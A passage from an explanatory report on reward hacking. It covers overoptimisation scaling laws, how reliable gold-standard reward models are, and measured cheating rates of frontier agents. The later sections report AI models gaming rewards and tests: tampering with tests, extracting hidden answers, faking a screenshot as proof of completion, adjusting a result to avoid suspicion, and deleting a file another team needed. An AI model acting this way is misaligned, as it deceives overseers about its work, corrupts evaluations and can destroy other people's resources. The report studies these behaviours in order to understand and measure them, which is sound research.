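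Skalse and colleagues describe their own definition as "arguably too strict". Under this definition, a dishwashing robot's surrogate is hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although no robot would find that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The surrogate must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and hacking occurs only if the optimised policy does worse than that reference. This is closer to the company's concern about whether training against the judge leaves customers worse off than the original model did.

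### Where the surrogate and the true reward part ways

An optimiser won't necessarily take a harmful step just because one exists. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) traces the path an optimiser takes through the space of visit frequencies. The frequencies that policies can achieve fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. On a face, the policy has stopped taking some action, so that action's frequency is zero and can't fall further.

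Inside the polytope, the quickest way to raise the surrogate is to move straight in its direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the face, and the true reward may then fall while the surrogate keeps rising. Suppose the surrogate points due east and the true reward points 60 degrees north of east. Each unit of distance travelled east raises the true reward by 0.5. If the path then meets a face running south-east, each unit along it adds 0.71 to the surrogate and takes 0.26 from the true reward. If the face ran north-east instead, each unit along it would raise the true reward by 0.97.

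An optimiser may meet many faces, and each time it changes direction, it risks lowering the true reward. This risk tends to grow because the surrogate rises less per unit of distance on each successive stretch. Later stretches are therefore closer to a right angle with the direction in which the surrogate rises fastest, so even a small disagreement between the two rewards can make the true reward fall while the surrogate rises.

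In the length example, the judge was wrong about long replies. Here, both rewards keep the same form everywhere, and the reversal comes from the limits on what the policy can do. By the time the path bends, the optimiser has used up the improvements that both rewards favour. More accurate scores for extreme cases would not fix this unless they also brought the directions of the two rewards closer together.

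To estimate how often a decline occurs, Karwowski and colleagues ran simulations in small environments: grids, cliff walks, and random and tree-shaped decision problems. In each run they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made ten surrogates by mixing in growing proportions of the other. They then optimised each surrogate under increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

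That percentage includes falls of any size and depends heavily on how the surrogates were sampled. Few teams would accept a judge that was mostly an unrelated random reward, but real judges also have systematic faults that a random blend lacks. In an earlier study cited by Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues designed flawed surrogates by hand and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. I would be wary of applying either figure to language models. The geometry is more useful than the percentage, and the paper also derives from it a rule for when to stop optimising.

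A smaller angle makes a decline less likely, but a small error can still cause a large loss in a long task. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the final goal earns a large reward M but is followed by a very long wait. The surrogate mistakenly gives an average of M/20 per step for staying at an intermediate stage. If a full cycle, including the wait, takes more than 20 steps, staying at that stage for ever scores better on the surrogate, and a fully optimised policy never reaches the goal.

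### How much information a safe surrogate needs

More capable optimisers get closer to a surrogate's exact maximum. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much a surrogate would have to contain for maximising it to be safe. In the paper's model, designers fix the surrogate in advance and it scores only final outcomes. The optimiser has complete information about its environment and maximises the surrogate exactly.

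They define catastrophe using two reference levels. A policy that knows nothing about its environment or about people's wishes is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. A very capable system that optimises a reward unrelated to people's wishes is far more dangerous, since it may rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the surrogate has to satisfy

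information about the true reward ≥ (1 / attainability) × D.

Attainability is the highest chance that a capable system could have of bringing about any single outcome it aims for. D is a KL divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

A toy example shows where the two factors come from. Suppose the possible outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups and exactly one group will turn out to be attainable, so each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The designers don't know which group it will be, so the outcome the surrogate ranks highest has to be safe in nearly all of the groups, and each group requires D bits of information. If one outcome in a million is safe and the designers want a 90% chance of a safe result, D is about 17.5 bits, and the total is 17.5 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. A choice between two replies carries at most one bit, so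 the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released contain at most about 8 kilobytes. If the reward model is built on a language model, however, any information about human wishes that it gained from its training text also counts towards the total.

Marklund and colleagues consider a case with far more outcomes, a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Each outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the surrogate might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. They suggest that if the surrogate counts outages, the agent could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator that tests its code. Designers could patch either fault once they knew of it, but they can't list all the possible faults beforehand.

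The weak point is the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes. If they were, knowing that one blackout is bad would not help predict whether another blackout a minute later is bad too. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting outcomes fall into groups with the same reward, so that the surrogate needs information only about each group. They argue that the surrogate would still need a huge amount of information, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. But this argument treats a group as attainable only when practically all of its members are. "The grid keeps running safely" is a very broad group, and a capable system could nearly always achieve some version of it. If people's preferences divide outcomes into groups this broad, attainability is close to 1 and the multiplier almost disappears. The result therefore depends on how well preferences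 generalise, which Marklund and colleagues assume rather than measure.

Their other main result is more encouraging. They limit capability with a KL penalty that keeps the system close to the harmless, uninformed policies. Under this penalty, for any positive amount of information, some surrogate containing no more than that amount does better than those policies at some level of optimisation pressure. They call this Goldilocks' Law, and it requires only that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The law establishes that such a surrogate exists, but the company can't use it to work out whether its own judge is good enough or how much pressure to apply.

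### How realistic the worst case is

Most of these results assume an optimiser that reaches the maximum, or count a harmful policy even if the optimiser may never find it. Training usually stops well short of a maximum. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, with some care, reward hacking had so far usually been avoidable in practice. But they also warn against relying on weak optimisers, because better optimisation can change behaviour abruptly. In one case they cite, a simulated running robot learned a cartwheeling motion that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

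A system can also perform far below the optimum and still be better than no system at all. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that much of the theory measures shortfall from the optimum, which doesn't distinguish a disappointing system from a disastrous one. They propose first comparing performance with what would happen if nobody deployed the system. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below that baseline without causing a catastrophe, so they add a second, much lower baseline, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. The gap between the two baselines provides a scale for measuring how much existing benefit a system has undone.

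The company's best argument for bounded optimisation is that best-of-n can't send a harmful draft the model never wrote, however bad the judge is. If one draft in 10,000 is harmful, at most 0.16% of messages will have a harmful draft among their 16. The three-output example failed at 64 drafts because its bad output was fairly common to begin with. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless developers add one, because many updates can turn a one-in-a-billion reply into the usual reply.

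Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar guarantee for small changes. If the surrogate counts the attributes that matter most at the current state, and the optimiser gives up omitted attributes only in exchange for counted ones, any sufficiently small change that raises the surrogate also raises true utility. The guarantee lapses as the system moves further from that state, and designers then have to choose the attributes again. They also show that if the optimiser can waste resources instead of trading them, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

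Maier and colleagues object that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because doing so would require a formal description of the goal that the surrogate replaces. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, with a safety margin. Their premise seems right for a system whose first serious failure would be irreversible. It is less decisive for the company, which can increase optimisation in small steps and check the 30-day results, provided it can tolerate a month of bad replies.

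## How far a surrogate can be optimised before results decline

A company can safely raise optimisation pressure only if it knows roughly where results begin to decline. Finding that point requires measuring the true objective at many levels of pressure. Human judgements cost too much for this, because results at neighbouring levels differ only slightly, so each level needs many labels. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large, fixed reward model in place of human judges. They called it the gold reward model and treated its score as the true objective.

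The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to written instructions, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train surrogate reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each surrogate, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. Typically the gold score rose and then fell while the surrogate score kept rising, which the researchers called overoptimisation.

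### The fitted curves

The curves are simplest in terms of the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, d = √KL. If the starting policy's average gold score is set to 0, and the standard deviation of gold scores to 1, the gold score after optimisation is approximately

best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

The coefficient a controls how steeply the score rises at first, and b controls how strongly the curve bends down. Both coefficients depend on the surrogate and the method.

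The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a / (2b),

and the gold score there is a²/(4b). Take a = 1 and b = 0.25, round numbers chosen for illustration. The peak is then at d = 2, or 4 nats, which the company would reach with about 147 drafts per message.

| Drafts per message | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
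| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 |

The gain changes little near the best number of drafts, so using seven times as many, or a seventh as many, reduces it by less than a tenth.

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1),

and the gold score there is b × d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, and the gain is 1.8. This peak is harder to forecast because the ratio a/b is in an exponent. Lowering b by an eighth, to 0.35, moves the peak from 20 nats to 41. The same proportional change moves a best-of-n peak by only 31%.

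Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. They didn't test the reinforcement learning formula on new data in this way, and it can't be right for very small d, where its slope is infinite. They also found no satisfactory formula for the surrogate's own score.

The company could fit the best-of-n curve to its own 30-day results, but it would need many of them. Suppose it sends some customers the best of 4 drafts and others the best of 16, and the share of problems solved is 6 and 8 percentage points higher, respectively, than with single drafts. The fitted curve then peaks at about 47 drafts. If the second gain were 9 points instead of 8, the curve would peak at about 6,300. But chance alone typically shifts the difference between two groups of 5,000 customers by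 a point when about half of all problems are solved.

### What moves the peak

Larger surrogates could be optimised further before results declined. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the surrogate's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* could be held constant across surrogate sizes, and only *b* fell as the surrogates grew, so the peak came later and was higher.

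More comparisons also helped, though the pattern was less regular. Surrogates of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two surrogates with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data, and they found weak evidence for this. If this held generally, the company could choose its judge with a quick test of that loss. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a different pattern in creative writing. The judges were language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that read two stories and named the better one, and a gold model with 32 billion parameters rated the policies. Judges trained to reason before answering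 agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set than judges trained to answer immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak gold rating. Even among successive versions of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference between them. The test also differed from the judges' task during policy training, because it used stories written by people, whereas the judges had to compare stories written by a policy that kept changing.

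The evidence on policy size is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its surrogate and gold scores was almost the same. Raychev and colleagues found that with a reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 of training, a 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320, and smaller ones near the end of the 460 recorded steps. These results need not conflict, since a larger policy may move further from its starting point in each step.

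The choice of optimisation method matters less than it appears to from the KL figures. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when we plot the gold score against the surrogate score instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different variants of Goodhart's law. The surrogate score rises roughly in a straight line with d, and they attribute the gap between that line's slope and the smaller a to regressional error. They attribute b mostly to extremal error, as the policy moves away from the responses on which the surrogate was trained. This interpretation is plausible, but their experiments don't test it directly. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a surrogate deliberately,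 and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### Methods that train no separate reward model

Some newer methods train the policy directly on human comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It starts from the e^(r/β) formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x.

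The last term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two replies to the same message. Developers can therefore put this expression into the usual loss for comparisons and train the policy directly. The policy also serves as the reward model, so training doesn't use a separate model to score unfamiliar replies.

Overoptimisation still occurs with direct alignment algorithms such as DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence grew, the models' win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most models did best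 after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly overoptimised at all. Policy size seems to matter more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but in these methods the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d (√KL), the best-of-n form, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve in √KL but do not show that the formula needs its logarithm.

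Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how weakly the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose the data contain two comparisons, one in which reply A beat reply B and one in which B beat A, and reply C appears in neither. If the starting policy wrote A and B equally often, the loss is lowest whenever the new policy also writes them equally often. The new policy could therefore write each half the time, or write each 1% of the time and C the other 98%, with the same loss. Nearly all possible replies are, like C, missing from real datasets. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

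### How much more preference data can help

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

In their model, the true rewards of all possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each reply has a probability p of suiting a given message. A policy uses the results of M comparisons to choose a suitable reply, and its average KL divergence from the starting policy must not exceed K. The starting policy's choices have nothing to do with the rewards. The theorem then says

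gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality. The average of any quantity f under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution, plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the second. Let f be the gain multiplied by any positive number t. Under the starting policy the gain is normally distributed around zero, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

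gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M follows from the number of replies compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the data contain no information about any others, so choosing a reply that was not compared gains nothing on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared replies suit the message, and no policy can do better than choose the best of them. The largest of m independent normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which gives the second limit. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of falling back on an average reply.

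To show that gains of this order are achievable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) replies, which uses all the comparisons and produces a complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked reply that suits the message. With a large enough KL budget, the gain is about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))). Since log √(2M) is half of log(2M), this gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of only about √2 when M is large. The same law holds when comparisons are noisy, because each reply is compared so many times that ranking replies by their share of wins gives nearly the right order.

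The data-limited ceiling therefore rises very slowly with more data. Raising M from 10,000 to 1,000,000 increases log M from 9.2 to 13.8, so the company would pay for a hundred times as many comparisons to raise the ceiling by a factor of √(13.8/9.2) = 1.22, or about 22%. Doubling the ceiling from its level at M = 10,000 would take 10¹⁶ comparisons. These figures ignore p. If only 1% of replies suit any given message, the hundredfold increase raises the ceiling by 37%.

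Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows in line with log(pM). Ignoring p again, the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released would support about 11 nats, while choosing the best of 16 drafts uses only 1.8. By this estimate, the company would gain more from extra drafts than from extra labels. But log M is not a safe budget, because the surrogate in the proof gives each reply the average true reward that the comparisons imply. Optimising such a surrogate too hard is wasteful but never harmful. A trained reward model also makes systematic errors, so results can decline much earlier.

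To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and surrogates with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. For each of ten dataset sizes, starting at 600 comparisons, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

For the smallest surrogate, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. √log M still explained more than 94% for larger surrogates, for noisy labels that reversed about a third of the preferences, and for a selection method that imitates training with a KL penalty. This is good evidence that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the square root, since log M explained 99.0% in the first case and did slightly better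 than √log M when the smallest surrogate had noisy labels. Statistical tests consistently favoured √log M only for the two larger surrogates with clean labels.

In the theory, a reply that nobody has compared offers no gain, but the experiment measured gains only on new replies to new prompts. The reward models must therefore have generalised from their training replies, which the theory represents only loosely, through p. The fitted curves also include a free constant, so the 22% applies to the theoretical ceiling, not the measured gains. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training for future work.

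### When the gold standard is itself a model

Every fitted curve above uses a model's scores as the truth. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies did the same, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to keep up with a training run. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the surrogate, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a reward model to capture fully (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). This setup reproduces the gap between the surrogate and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

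In one example from their paper, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 drafts, the surrogate selects "A sponge", which the gold model scores at 0.48. With 30,000 drafts, it selects a sentence about potholes as a structural weakness in roads, which the gold model scores at 0.55. The gold score rises even though a wrong answer has replaced the right one.

Raychev and colleagues also acknowledge limits in their own gold model. They trained it on Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories written by people, but nobody checked its judgements of the policies' stories. At the peak of one highly rated policy, 94% of the stories began with the same line. When a different judge model compared stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge, it chose those from the immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an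 even split.

A gold model can make a surrogate look safer to optimise than it is. If the two models share a mistake, perhaps because they had similar training, the gold score rises with the surrogate score even as real quality falls. Gold labels are also more consistent than human ones, which makes them easier to learn. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested the effect of this by running the same training methods on preferences from crowdworkers, from a deliberately varied and noisy set of simulated annotators, and from a single GPT-4 prompt. With the crowdworkers and the noisy simulation, win rates rose and then fell as the surrogate score increased. With the single prompt they never fell, and picking the best of 1,024 responses looked far better than it did with human judges. Individual human labels differed from the majority verdict 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues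 found a decline even with perfectly consistent labels, so noise isn't the only cause, but the noise in human labels could make the decline start earlier.

A gold model may also be biased the other way, underrating unfamiliar outputs that people would like and so showing a decline that isn't real. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this risk by using three leading models from different companies and counting a criterion as met only if all three agree. Each model agreed with medical and scientific graders about as well as such graders agree with each other, but the paper still calls the panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth".

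The decline also appears in studies that measured human preferences or correct answers directly, so it is not an artefact of gold models. Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarisation policies to different degrees against an early reward model and asked labellers to compare the summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation but got worse with more, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), a model with 6 billion parameters chose among candidate solutions, and accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates, then began to fall. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rise and fall in accuracy on school mathematics problems with an open reward model. Gui and colleagues found few declines, but this is only weak evidence to the contrary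 because most of their tests had just 32 answers per problem to choose from, far fewer than 400.

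## How a system raises its score without improving the outcome

The company's policy can earn a higher score from the judge by writing better replies or by means that do nothing for the customer. Researchers call the second gaming or reward hacking. It can take the form of two of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. In the causal variant, the system changes something that usually accompanies quality but does not produce it. In the adversarial variant, it acts on the scoring itself.

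### Changing what accompanies quality

Suppose half of the drafts for each message contain numbered steps. Drafts with steps solve the problem 80% of the time and drafts without them 40% of the time, because the model tends to write steps when it has identified the fault. The steps themselves make no difference. The judge learns from the staff's comparisons that steps go with better replies, so it adds points for steps.

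Under best-of-n, the bonus is useful because the company sends drafts with steps, and 80% of them solve the problem, compared with 60% of random drafts. Reinforcement learning may instead teach the model to earn the bonus by adding steps to every reply, whether or not it has found the fault. Scores then go up, but the share of problems solved stays at 60%. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty only makes existing replies more or less likely, so it would preserve the link between steps and solutions. In practice, each update changes parameters that affect all replies, and the model probably learns to add steps everywhere more easily than it learns to diagnose faults.

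These replies are all ordinary, so this is not the extremal failure. To detect it, the company would have to add the steps to a reply, or remove them, and see whether that changed anything for the customer. More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal it, because the correlation in them is real.

In the best-known early case, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 to play a boat-racing game, with the game's score as the reward. The boat went round in circles collecting powerups instead of completing the race, as Rogero (2026) recounts in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. People who race around the course collect powerups as they progress, but the agent found a way to collect them without progressing. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a full race takes 100 seconds and earns 1,000 points, while a 10-second circle earns 150, then circling earns 1,500 points in the same time, so an agent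 that maximises points should circle. It doesn't need to know what its designers wanted, and Rogero notes that simple algorithms found such behaviour more or less by accident.

Language models have produced similar cases. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, but it scored outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than comparable outputs that did not. Models trained with it learned to mention creatures, and the habit grew when OpenAI fine-tuned new models on their outputs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview added many disclaimers and caveats to its answers to raise a reward for honesty. Adding caveats does not make an answer honest, even though honest answers often contain them. Anthropic discarded three days of the model's training, partly for this reason.

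A surrogate can have this kind of fault before anyone optimises against it. In a 2018 study that Rogero cites, models trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise scans from hospitals with high pneumonia rates, and they did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

### Acting on the scoring

The company's policy might start adding text that raises the judge's score but does nothing for the customer. If the policy can also edit customer records, it could mark unsolved problems as solved. That would corrupt the 30-day outcome as well as the score, so comparing the two would no longer reveal the fault. Coding agents have the same opportunity whenever they can access the tests that check their work. Rogero describes some agents that write code to fit particular tests and others that tamper with the tests.

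Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant involves an agent with goals of its own, but interference with scoring does not always require one. In an early experiment, a simulated claw learned to hover in front of a ball, which made a human observer think it had grasped the ball, because training rewarded positions that looked right. Many recent cases are harder to explain this way. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification in the model's written reasoning. In an intermediate case from the Mythos Preview run, the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic attributes this to training environments whose instructions did mention one.

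### Why training favours gaming

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, however they got their scores. Suppose one reply in 10,000 initially contains an exploit that scores ten points more than any other reply. Under a KL penalty with β at 1, the best policy multiplies the exploit's relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000, so it appears in 69% of replies.

Shortcuts also tend to take less effort than the task, and the difference matters most when the task is hard. Suppose a coding agent tries a shortcut in 2% of its runs, and the shortcut works half of the time. If its honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, shortcuts account for less than 2% of its successes. If its honest attempts succeed only 1% of the time, shortcuts account for about half of its successes, so about half of what training reinforces is cheating. If the task is impossible without cheating,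 every success is a shortcut. This fits Anthropic's experience that environments which allow cheating, or which a model can't solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. When Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks.

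A capable model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is a more general strategy than any single shortcut. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scorer in an evaluation or a monitor after release. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for an odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even number.

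Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that a model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about rewards. A model that seeks reward may also behave impeccably as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

*Physics of RL*, a post about a toy mathematical model, suggests why training might spread this tendency. The model sorts training attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the share that do, its growth roughly follows an equation from evolutionary theory:

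change in p ∝ p(1 − p) × (average reward with such reasoning − average reward without it)

Each approach also improves with practice, and practice in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. In a single environment, a skill specific to it can come to dominate by improving faster. With 100 environments and the same total training, a skill useful in only one of them gets about 1% of the practice, while reasoning about the grader may get practice in all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking can therefore become dominant even from a very low starting probability if the environments are varied enough. The variety required approximately follows a power law in that starting probability.

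The post's hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This would be a problem because varied training is also the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong cue. But the toy model behind the hypothesis assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skills. Readers of the post questioned both assumptions. Drives specific to one context might lead to better strategies there, and reward-seeking may have no net benefit if it only works on top of skills the model needs anyway. The post's evidence comes from simulations of the toy model's equations, not from experiments on language models.

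### How often current models cheat

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that cheating had made its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. The time horizon, one of METR's main measurements, is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

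METR's standard method counts the cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts raises the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes raises it to over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable measurements.

None of these ways of scoring cheating attempts is obviously right. Counting an attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the estimates robust and judged the model's ability partly from other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared.

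METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about the findings, reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. One agent presented a fake screenshot of a web app as evidence that it had finished its task. Another saw the correct answer by accident and widened its confidence interval so the result would not look suspiciously precise. Rogero reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a test called MirrorCode.

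In its cybersecurity tests, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as any action that goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 475 runs per model. The model with METR's highest detected rate does not stand out here, and chance alone could explain the difference between its rate and that of either of the other two GPT models.

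*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly.

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

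### Why the rates are not comparable

| Evaluator | Tasks | What the rate is a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Hardest tasks in its risk report | Successful runs | 16% |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | All runs | 9.1% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| Kouremetis | Cybersecurity | Successful runs | 37.1% |
| Gray Swan | Ordinary agent tasks | All runs, averaged over scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% |

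Changing the denominator can more than halve a rate. In Kouremetis's data, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, but those cheating runs were only 15.4% of all runs. Averaging over scenarios can hide cheating that is concentrated in one of them. An agent would get Gray Swan's 0.8% if it never cheated in 24 scenarios and cheated in one run out of five in the 25th. The average would then understate the risk for a user whose work resembled that last scenario.

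The evaluators also disagree about what to count. Gray Swan includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files and deleted a large file that another team was still using. This might not fall under METR's definition, which concerns exploiting the evaluation or breaking a task's rules.

Detection is another source of error. AISI uses another AI model to search the records of each run. This monitor misses some cases, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. Efroni (2026) considers both human inspection and AI judges unreliable, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses software to detect when an agent takes them. This makes the count more dependable, though an agent may also find a shortcut that nobody planted.

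The wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat. Kouremetis's strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, an added warning made four of the models cheat more, and some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure.

Because of these differences, the drop from GPT-5.6 Sol's rates in other tests to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% can't be read as a trend. Even within Gray Swan's results, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash may differ in size and training as well as in age. Research is also mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero lists studies that found they generally do, though some developers' models were exceptions, and one study that found the opposite.

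### Whether a falling rate means the cause has gone

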